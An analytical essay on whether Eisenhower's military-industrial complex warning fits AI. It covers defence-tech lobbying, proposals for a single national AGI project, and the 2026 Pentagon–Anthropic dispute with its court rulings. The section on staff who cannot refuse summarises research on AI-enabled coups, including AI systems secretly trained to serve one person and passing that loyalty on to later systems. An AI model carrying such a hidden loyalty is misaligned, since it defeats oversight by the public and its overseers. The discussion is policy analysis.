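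The Bulletin's choice of firms exaggerates the growth in lobbying. It picked companies that hold contracts now and looked back to a time when some of them barely existed, so their lobbying was almost bound to have risen. The amount is also small compared with the $11.7 million that Lockheed Martin alone spent on lobbying of all kinds in 2025. But the newer companies spend much more in proportion to their military sales, by a calculation from Toh and Ayoub's figures.

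| Company | Defence contract revenue, fiscal year 2025 | Lobbying, 2025 | Lobbying per $1 million of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $76 billion | $11.7 million | about $150 |
| RTX (formerly Raytheon) | $35 billion | $10.6 million | about $300 |
| Anduril | $912 million | $1.7 million | about $1,900 |
| Palantir | $903 million | $4.4 million | about $4,900 |

Some of this difference comes from size, since any company needs a minimum staff in Washington, and Palantir also lobbies on matters other than defence. The rest may be spending on contracts the companies hope to win. Investors expect growth. In February 2026 the stock market valued Palantir at $324 billion, more than four of the five largest arms makers. Venture capital investment in defence technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025. Investors who paid these prices need the Pentagon to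 buy much more, which is the shared interest in expansion that Eisenhower described.

Anduril may also be building support in Congress the way older contractors did. The company is based in California but has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and announced plans for more in Ohio and Rhode Island. Cheap land or available workers could also explain these locations.

The second Trump administration brought people from these companies into government. Michael Obadal left Anduril to become undersecretary of the army, promising to give up his remaining stock and stay out of most matters affecting the company. Michael Kratsios, a former executive of Scale AI, became the president's science adviser, and Stephen Feinberg, whose investment firm had put money into military contractors, became deputy secretary of defence. In 2025 the army also commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant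 colonels in its reserve to advise on AI, including Shyam Sankar of Palantir and others from Meta and OpenAI. The army says they will have no part in its contracts, but their advice could increase demand for what their companies sell. People have also moved from government to industry, including Christian Brose, the former Senate staff director who counted the defence firms that vanished in the 1990s, who is now Anduril's chief strategy officer.

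### Who depends on whom

The first claim in the strong form of Eisenhower's thesis is that the government and the companies depend on each other. Revenue gives a rough test. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. Axios put it near $70 billion in September, citing unnamed sources. The full $200 million would be 0.5 percent of the lower figure and 0.3 percent of the higher one, or one to two days of revenue.

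Lockheed Martin's annual report for 2024 attributes 73 percent of its sales to the US government. If the Pentagon stopped buying from both companies, Lockheed could not survive in anything like its present form, while OpenAI would lose very little of its income.

This counts heavily against the version of the thesis in which companies depend on military contracts. Kurth described producers that needed the next contract to keep their factories open, and Melman described a Pentagon that controlled companies with no other customer. Neither account fits a developer that earns hundreds of times as much from other sources as from military work. Palantir is different, because a surge in military work helped make it profitable in 2022. Conclusions about Palantir or Anduril therefore do not necessarily apply to OpenAI or Google.

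The military may instead depend on AI companies. According to Toh and Ayoub, it used Anthropic's model Claude in its January 2026 attack on Venezuela, and to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the strikes on Iran the next month. If officers come to rely on a model whose maker does not need their money, the company has the stronger position in a negotiation. That would reverse the relationship Melman described, and would be closer to Eisenhower's second warning, about officials who depend on experts, than to his first.

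But the company's position depends on how hard it is for the Pentagon to replace it. When Google left Maven, other companies took its place. The Pentagon signed with four developers in 2025 and added more companies in 2026, including Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI. Losing one model is an inconvenience if several others can do the same job, but if officers have built their procedures around it, switching to an equally good rival could still take months.

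The government can also benefit AI companies through its policy decisions. President Trump repealed an order that had required AI companies to disclose the results of safety tests, tried to stop the states from regulating AI, and relaxed export controls on advanced chips. Decisions like these could be worth far more to a developer than $200 million. A company might accept a small military contract partly to stay on good terms with the officials who make these decisions. The revenue test does not measure this kind of dependence, so it weakens the thesis but does not refute it.

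### Whether closer ties increase competition

In *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex* (2024), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued that the government was creating a new version of what Eisenhower had feared. He was criticising a national security memorandum in which President Biden told agencies to adopt AI quickly and help private developers obtain what they needed. The cost of training a leading model was growing by a factor of about 2.4 each year, so only a few companies could afford it. Faster purchasing would favour those companies, and agencies would build AI into more of their work without what Frazier called a plan B. He expected this to create power that voters could not hold to account.

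He compared this with Boeing, one of only three companies competing to launch the country's national security satellites. When Boeing got into trouble, Congress had to consider how to protect the government if the company went bankrupt. Frazier wanted agencies to buy from more AI developers, use only thoroughly tested models, and put more of the country's effort into peaceful uses such as medicine and safer cars.

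Two months later, in his farewell address, Biden warned of a "tech-industrial complex." His concern was broader than Frazier's and included extreme wealth, misinformation and the power of social media companies. He did not describe a bargain between those companies and the Pentagon, and his own memorandum had just encouraged closer ties between them. Frazier's argument is therefore more useful for judging a fused AI effort, though Biden's phrase is much better known.

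Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Defense Reformation*, his October 2024 essay, he blamed the mergers that followed the Last Supper for separating the defence industry from commercial innovation. He argued that closer ties, faster purchasing and less regulation would bring back the competition the Pentagon had lost. His company gained from the changes he recommends, but it also has a real grievance. A 1994 law requires the Pentagon to look for commercial products before building its own, yet Palantir had to sue in 2016 to win a contract with the army.

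Anduril's replacement of Microsoft on the headset supports Sankar's argument, as does the fact that two companies founded since 2000 now earn about $900 million a year each in a market that five firms dominated. Frazier also underestimated how quickly new developers could catch up with the leading ones. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it had a Pentagon agreement two years later, though it needed the kind of money Frazier thought newcomers would lack.

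Toh and Ayoub find less competition than the number of new companies suggests. Much of the spending has gone to a handful of companies, and some of those earn money even when a rival wins a contract. Anthropic's model reaches the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. The drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI depend on Palantir for key parts of their technology. In 2025 the army combined all 75 of its contracts with Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Sankar has urged the Pentagon to make more use of other transaction agreements, which let a company that wins an early competition avoid a later one.

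Frazier and Sankar both want more companies to compete for government work, which would give officials more choice and probably better prices. As with the F-111, competition alone would not limit the programme. Frazier at least wants AI policy to concentrate on civilian uses, which would limit it.

### Rival money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025 a group of investors and AI companies formed Leading the Future, a super PAC, or committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It opposes candidates it believes would slow AI down. Its backers include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and several investors with a stake in military technology, such as Marc Andreessen, an early investor in Anduril, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. They modelled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that spent heavily in 2024 to help defeat two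 prominent Democrats who favoured stricter regulation of that industry. Meta announced plans for its own committee.

Anthropic backed the other side, announcing in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future ran advertisements against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, and a committee funded by Public First Action supported him. At OpenAI, Brockman backed Leading the Future while some employees supported the Guardrails Alliance, a committee that wants stronger rules, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

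The pluralists would have predicted this, and it is hard to reconcile with Mills's picture of an elite that settles its differences in private. Fairshake's success suggests the spending could also make some legislators afraid to regulate AI. But the committees are fighting over how strictly to regulate AI companies, and a candidate on either side can still vote for every military contract.

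## Proposals for a single national AI project, 2024 to 2025

Developers can fund opposing sides in an election only while there is more than one developer. In 2024 and 2025, several researchers and a commission that advises Congress considered combining the leading developers into one national project. Some recommended it, while others only expected it. Their designs ranged from a full merger at a guarded site to separate controls over companies that stayed private. The thesis about AI depends largely on whether any independent developer would remain to contradict the government's partner.

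### Aschenbrenner's merger

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI before founding an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. In June 2024 he published a 165-page essay on the coming decade. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called it a useful synthesis of Silicon Valley conversations but said it relied on a lot of speculation. In the essay's chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

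He expected a frightening demonstration to set it off, such as an AI system breaking into critical computer networks by itself. Officials would then ask whether the country needed another Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the atomic bomb. The leading developers would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and electricity.

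Aschenbrenner thought that the government would not have to own the companies, because defence contracts, or a joint venture between the developers, the cloud companies and the state, could make the work "functionally a project of the national security state". He compared this to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He found the comparison reassuring, because Boeing had built bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. He expected AI companies to turn to civilian uses "once the initial peril has passed", but did not say who would decide that it had. Lockheed, however, was one of Kurth's examples of a company that received a new weapons contract whenever an old one ended.

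### The commission's Manhattan Project

Five months later, the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to build AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They included Aaron Friedberg, who had written a history of why the Cold War did not turn the United States into a garrison state, and Jacob Helberg, an adviser to Palantir's chief executive.

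The commission proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defence give AI equipment a "DX rating". Suppliers must fill orders with this rating before any others, so chip makers would have to serve the national project before developers outside it.

A multiyear contract and priority ratings for chips would both strengthen the coalition Eisenhower feared, whatever their merits in a race with China. The contract would give Congress fewer occasions to reconsider, and the ratings could eliminate rivals without a law against them. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) noted that a literal reading of the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind such ratings, might let a president monopolise computing power and so effectively ban the largest training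 runs elsewhere. She added that lawyers dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

The commission did not ask for companies to merge, and several could have competed for the contracts it proposed. Neither of the two steps it recommended dealt with oversight. Congress did not create such a programme in the following year.

### Control without a merger

A government can get much of the same control through smaller steps. Cheng and Katzke (2024) predicted in *Soft Nationalization* that Washington would tighten its control over developers one policy at a time as its security concerns grew, and would take them over completely only as a last resort. It might restrict sales of advanced chips, require security clearances for researchers, test models before release or buy shares in the companies. They called accounts of a new Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive"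 and pointed out that the industry already had more than $1 trillion in private funding.

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, argues that the word "nationalisation" can obscure as much as it clarifies. Melman had made a similar point about the Pentagon, which he thought managed arms makers it did not own. Under soft nationalisation, each control would have its own justification, but together they could let officials decide what a company trains and who may use it. Congress might never vote on the whole arrangement. The companies would stay separate, though, and a court could strike down one control and leave the rest in place.

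The Genesis Mission was the closest the government came to starting a national project in these years. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order required the Department of Energy to combine the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories into one platform, where researchers would train AI models for science and use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to test hypotheses. The department had to identify at least 20 scientific problems and try to show within 270 days that the platform could work on one of them.

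The order fell far short of a merger. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but these companies kept their own models and customers and continued to compete. The order gave officials no power over what the companies trained. It depended on money from Congress, and a later president could revoke it. But it brought the developers closer to the department that builds and maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and it required a yearly progress report to the president but none to Congress.

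### Why the state might need to take charge

Supporters of a merger base their case on how powerful they expect superintelligence, AI much smarter than any person, to be. If Aschenbrenner was right that it would at first be the most powerful weapon in existence, a private company that owned it could overpower the government, and voters could not remove the company's chief executive. Democracies settled long ago that elected governments should command the armed forces, and he thought the radical proposal was to let businessmen hold such power and hope they used it kindly.

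Aschenbrenner wrote that AI companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He was presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days. Elections, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for much longer. On this view, a merger would address Eisenhower's second warning by putting the scientific-technological elite under elected command.

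Security is the most practical reason for a single national project. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserted that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company had reached level three on the five-level security scale used by RAND, a research organisation. A company at level three could probably stop criminal gangs, but stopping a foreign state would require a higher level. Aschenbrenner thought only the government could provide the vetting, monitoring and physical protection required.

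A single project with a comfortable lead could also slow down to work on safety, while competing companies may each fear that another will overtake them if they pause to make a system safe. Having more projects also raises the chance that one of them will build something nobody can control, even if every company behaves honestly.

Aschenbrenner admitted that he was not confident a government project would be competent, but he argued that every alternative looked worse. That comparison depends on whether the government could get the same security without a merger and whether the institutions he trusted would still work once the project existed.

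### What competition protects

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, concluded that centralising was "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but called this judgement very uncertain. On security, the paper argued that the government could secure several companies by protecting them itself or by setting strict standards, which the companies would have strong commercial reasons to meet. A single project would have more resources for defence but would also attract more determined spies, and if it grew large enough, it could have more people and buildings for them to target.

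Competition restrains AI developers. A rival has the expertise to recognise misconduct and a motive to expose it, and a company that keeps its best model to itself loses business to competitors. A single project could hold back its best systems and leave Congress, the courts, the press and other firms with much weaker ones. It would probably also work more closely with the White House, because the president would no longer divide his attention among several companies.

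Forethought also disputed Aschenbrenner's claim that some form of national project was inevitable. It argued that although rising costs push towards fewer developers, two companies could share the revenue and both make money if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train. Defence contracts would let the government play a large part without a single project. Aschenbrenner also expected contracts, so the disagreement is over whether they would keep rival companies separate or bring them together.

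Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also expect a merger of the companies to concentrate power. They think both competition and a merger are too dangerous, and favour an international halt to the most advanced development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares a US national project with light regulation of private companies. In their judgement, choosing the national project would lower the risk of misuse by terrorists and others from high to low, but raise the risks of war and of a bad political order becoming permanent from medium to high. They rated the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases.

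### An illustration: five bodies or one

Merging rival developers into one project could make abuses of a government AI programme less likely to be exposed. Suppose, using invented figures, that five independent bodies, such as competing developers, can each see enough of the programme to have a 20 percent chance of exposing a particular abuse. The chance that all five miss it or keep quiet is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent, which leaves a 67 percent chance that at least one exposes it. If the five merge into one body that still has a 20 percent chance, the chance that the abuse stays hidden rises to 80 percent.

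The result depends heavily on the assumption that the companies act independently. Five companies might all depend on the same leaked document, obey the same secrecy order or fear losing the same customer. Suppose that in half of all cases they act as one, so that either all of them expose the abuse or none does, and that in the other half they act independently. The chance of exposure is then half of 20 percent plus half of 67 percent, or 44 percent. In this model, the share of cases in which they act as one equals the correlation between any two of them.

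| Correlation between the five bodies | Chance that at least one exposes the abuse | Advantage over one merged body |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 47 points |
| 0.25 | 55% | 35 points |
| 0.5 | 44% | 24 points |
| 0.75 | 32% | 12 points |
| 1 | 20% | none |

The case of the telephone companies that helped the NSA suggests that the correlation can be high, because they all faced the same secrecy and none exposed the abuse, even though they were rivals. An AI developer with a classified contract would face that secrecy too. Secrecy can also reduce each company's chance of exposing abuse. If that chance fell from 20 percent to 10 percent, the chance that at least one of five independent companies would expose the abuse would be only 41 percent.

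A merged body's chance of exposing abuse could also differ from 20 percent. Inspectors with full access might do better than five rivals who see only fragments, but they would need to expose the abuse two-thirds of the time to match five independent rivals, or 44 percent of the time to match rivals with a correlation of 0.5. A merger could also push the figure below 20 percent, because an official who suspected the project would have no outside expert to consult. Exposure does not guarantee a remedy either, as the telephone companies' customers found.

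### Staff who cannot refuse

Most abuses of power require many people's cooperation, and any of those people can refuse or warn the public. A coup needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer it and technicians to keep the equipment running. In August 1991 elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argued that advanced AI could remove this check. A leader whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and technicians would not need to persuade people to do it.

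Davidson and his colleagues described three dangers. The head of a government or a company could replace staff with AI systems that obeyed only him. Someone could secretly train a system to serve one person, and that system might pass its loyalty on to later systems it helped build. Or a small group could keep for itself the models best at hacking, planning or designing weapons. A merger makes the third danger almost automatic, since no rival would have comparable models. It also makes a secret loyalty easier to hide, because fewer outsiders would know enough to look for it.

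AI could replace staff in a government project as easily as in a company, which weakens the best part of the case for merging. Aschenbrenner argued in a footnote that the head of an AI company who attempted a coup would not need his employees' help, because AI would by then have replaced most of them. He counted generals who refuse illegal orders among the country's tested safeguards, but they protect it only while the government needs generals. The same applies to the civil servants who restrain their superiors in Michaels's account.

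Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders and record every instruction they receive. Davidson and his colleagues recommended such rules. A system that always refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than human staff, who often go along with their superiors. But whoever trains a system can retrain it to obey. People outside the project therefore need to be able to examine the training, and a merger would leave fewer of them.

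### A race with no agreed finish

Competition with China would be a reason to create a national project and to expand it. It is a better reason than the missile gap was, because China does have capable AI companies and a government that supports them. But outsiders would struggle to tell how close the race was, because estimates of Chinese progress would rest on secret intelligence, as estimates of Soviet missiles did, and the people best able to interpret them would work for the project.

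Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a division inside the project that would track adversaries' progress and prepare for diplomatic crises. The project needs this information, but its budget would depend on how serious the division judged the threat to be. The division could therefore exaggerate the threat without anybody lying. An analysis from an agency with no share in the project's budget would at least give Congress something to compare with the division's.

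A merger could also intensify the race. Forethought suggested that China might respond by combining its own developers, working faster and trying harder to steal American models. The project's leaders could then cite these responses as proof that the country needed the project, even though the project had caused some of them. A merger might also fail to provide the advantage its supporters value most, the freedom to slow down. Even with a large American lead, a president who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it awkward to pause.

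### How the Manhattan Project and Apollo ended

Supporters most often cite the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme, which were similar in size but ended very differently. Spending on each peaked at 0.4 percent of gross domestic product, equal to about $100 billion a year today, according to Aschenbrenner's figures, which The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats.

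The Manhattan Project began in 1942 out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. By the end of 1944, an American intelligence mission had found that the German effort was far behind. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but the work continued. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the project had finished its first weapon, so the original justification no longer applied when the United States used the bombs against Japan in August.

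After the war, Congress did take control of the atomic weapons program. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it to a new civilian commission, and the army dissolved the Manhattan district the next year, but the laboratories and factories remained. The chemical company DuPont, which had never wanted to stay in the business, left the plutonium works at Hanford in 1946, and General Electric took over. By 1967 the country had more than 31,000 nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union's first atomic test, in 1949, explains part of that growth, so institutions looking for work cannot account for all of it. But Los Alamos, where Robert Oppenheimer's staff designed the first bombs, still designs nuclear weapons and is one of the laboratories in the Genesis Mission.

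NASA, the civilian space agency, began cutting back Apollo in 1968, a year before the first Moon landing, when it decided to stop making the Saturn V rocket. It cancelled three planned landings in 1970 and flew the last one in December 1972. NASA's share of federal spending fell from 4.4 percent in 1966 to about 1 percent in 1975. The agency survived, and one of its main suppliers, North American Rockwell, went from building the Apollo spacecraft to winning the space shuttle contract in 1972, broadly as Kurth's follow-on imperative would predict. But Apollo itself ended, despite its contractors and the about 400,000 people it had employed.

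Apollo was easier to end than the nuclear weapons programme, mostly for reasons other than its size. Kennedy had set a public goal with a date, and everyone could see when the astronauts reached it. Congress openly debated the cost each year. The military and intelligence services did not depend on moon landings, whereas nuclear weapons became part of the country's daily defence. Much of the information needed to judge how many weapons the country required was secret.

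A national AI project would resemble the Manhattan Project on most of these points. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, and experts could argue for years about whether a system had met that standard. Meeting it would hardly end the demand, since the armed forces would want to use the system and then replace it with a better one. A national AI project would also differ from both programmes because AI companies have large civilian businesses, so they could survive its end better than a bomb factory could. That should make them less desperate to prolong the project, unless it had taken over those businesses.

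### Safeguards for a central project

Aschenbrenner conceded that hardly anyone had worked out the checks and balances his project would need. He suggested that the Senate should confirm its main officials, and noted that the Manhattan Project had been hidden from Congress and even from the vice president. Confirmation would let senators question the leaders before work began but give them little control afterwards, because the Senate can remove a confirmed official only by convicting them at trial after the House has impeached them.

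Hastings-Woodhouse proposed the most detailed internal structure, without taking a position on whether the government should centralise AI development. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to block the training of a new model or an expansion of a system's capabilities. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency halt. Teams would report dangerous capabilities at regular intervals and whenever they increased computing power by a set amount. Employees could object to decisions anonymously through a representative.

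She took her model for urgent warnings from CRITIC, a system the intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. CRITIC shows that a bureaucracy can move bad news quickly when its leaders want to hear it, but it is weaker evidence about news they would rather suppress. Any official could write a CRITIC message, but as of 1979 only the NSA could send it on to its final destination. If the project's managers controlled the channel for dissent, they could delay complaints about themselves.

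The board would be a real check because Congress would give it the power to say no. Its strength would depend on who appointed its members, whether the president could remove them and whether they could hire their own experts. After a merger, nearly everyone with recent experience of the most advanced models might work for the project or hope to. A board that relied on the project's own tests would have the same weakness that the Bell Report found in officials who depended on contractors.

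Forethought suggested that the project could be limited to training the base model and testing its safety. It would then have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The law could also forbid the project to lobby, advertise or invest in media companies. These limits address the sources of the iron triangle more directly than a board does, since they restrict the project's political activity and keep knowledge outside it. Forethought doubted the limits would hold. Unlike a company with competitors, a monopoly does not have to serve customers to survive, so it would share its models only as long as the government enforced the rule.

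Including allied governments could add outside oversight, because officials from several countries would be harder for one president to control. Belfield proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies, which would begin with a pilot and later absorb the remaining projects. But the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which Aschenbrenner held up as a model, is a discouraging precedent. In that secret agreement, Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons without each other's consent. Congress, which did not know about the agreement, cut Britain off from most American atomic information in 1946, and Britain gave up its veto in 1948. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) later explored versions of an international project, but Forethought published most of it as unfinished work that it did not plan to continue.

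These designs mostly omit a simpler safeguard, an expiry date like the one that helped to end the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. A law creating a national AI project could lapse every two or three years unless Congress renewed it. It could also require at least one capable developer to stay outside the project, with its own supply of chips and no classified contract. In the arithmetic above, adding a second independent body raises the chance of exposing an abuse from 20 percent to 36 percent, a larger gain than from any later addition. Keeping a developer outside would weaken some of the security that a merger is meant to provide, because its weights would be one more target for spies.

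## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026

In late February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, one of the four AI developers it had signed agreements with the previous July. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. By autumn each side had won a ruling in a different court. Under the strong form of Eisenhower's thesis, AI companies and officials act together, so a public dispute like this should not have happened, or should have changed little about how the military uses AI.

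### What the companies had promised

Few terms of the July 2025 agreements were public until the news site The Intercept sued the government for the records. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, draws on more than 400 pages of those records. Each agreement offered a company up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to combat.

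The agreements also allowed the Pentagon to give the companies test data and brief them on its missions, the threats it faced and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would report on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and comment on the Pentagon's AI adoption strategy. Google would also brief officials on how adversaries used AI. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies would join military staff in tabletop exercises that simulated a crisis.

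The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of future models, so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products. Her objection applies even more to the advice on strategy, because what a company tells the military about how quickly to adopt AI almost inevitably affects its own sales. Still, the developers know more about their unreleased models than anyone else, so officials would be worse informed if they never asked them. The Bell Report argued in 1962 that the government needed enough experts of its own to judge what contractors told it.

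OpenAI's partnership with the Pentagon grew closer under an amendment dated 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The amendment allows OpenAI to place engineers with military units to help staff use its system. These units include the combatant commands, which direct operations.

The government blacked out that amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. Citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, it also removed descriptions of products it had added to the agreements since July 2025. The released papers on Google and xAI have no oversight section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, which may contain one. In two other documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to keep its models from refusing military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract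 had no such provision.

### How the talks broke down

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute, most of it uncontested, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review, with these limits in force.

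In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on its use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

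On 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defence Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

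Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly completed its own agreement for classified networks the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed".

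Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, four days after announcing it. The government's entire analysis was a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called Anthropic a hostile party that might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On 4 March, the day the company received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

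### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two laws, which courts review separately. Lin heard one in California and temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude".

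The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April its judges refused to suspend the second designation while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

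On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describe the majority's reasoning.

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
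| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | None once the Pentagon had installed a model | It could train restrictions into a model beforehand |
| Fairness of the procedure | No proper notice or hearing before the penalty | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |
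| Outcome | Designation and wider bans struck down | Designation upheld |

The judges' findings about Claude are easier to reconcile than their rulings. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model the Pentagon had installed. The government dropped its claim that the company had a back door and relied instead on a lack of "trust". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, considered Claude's training, before installation. Because Anthropic trained Claude to refuse some tasks, he thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" using it might "fail to engage".

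A company with no control over an installed model could still have trained it to refuse certain orders. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but the judges disagreed about how much that helps. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. The majority's reasoning could therefore apply to any developer that trains its models to refuse some requests, as all the leading ones do.

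Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected to this in her dissent. She wrote that a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security. In her view, Congress passed the law with sabotage by foreign adversaries in mind, and an American company that openly built safety limits into its product did not fit that description.

The two courts disagreed more directly about motive. Lin noted that nobody in the government had recorded a concern about supply chain risk until the negotiations became public, and that Michael had complained in his memorandum of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also had to judge Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on private dealings with the company, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from military work. A government that only wanted a supplier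 willing to accept its terms could have ordered that exclusion, but would have had little reason to order the other two measures.

After both rulings, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. The ban on other agencies using Claude and on contractors' private business with Anthropic remained blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's argument that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court. The request was apparently still pending in early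 December.

### Whether the state dominates the companies

Much of this dispute fits Melman's view of the Pentagon as the head office of the arms industry. Hegseth set the terms and the deadline himself, and he had a replacement for Anthropic ready on the day the deadline expired. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, his successors will have strong leverage over any supplier that builds limits into its product.

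The government also put pressure on Anthropic even though the company earns little from military work. Hegseth told defence contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic, which threatened its revenue from other businesses. Anthropic told the court that more than 100 business customers had contacted it in fear or confusion, and that one partner had switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. It estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Comparing military revenue with total sales does not account for this kind of power either.

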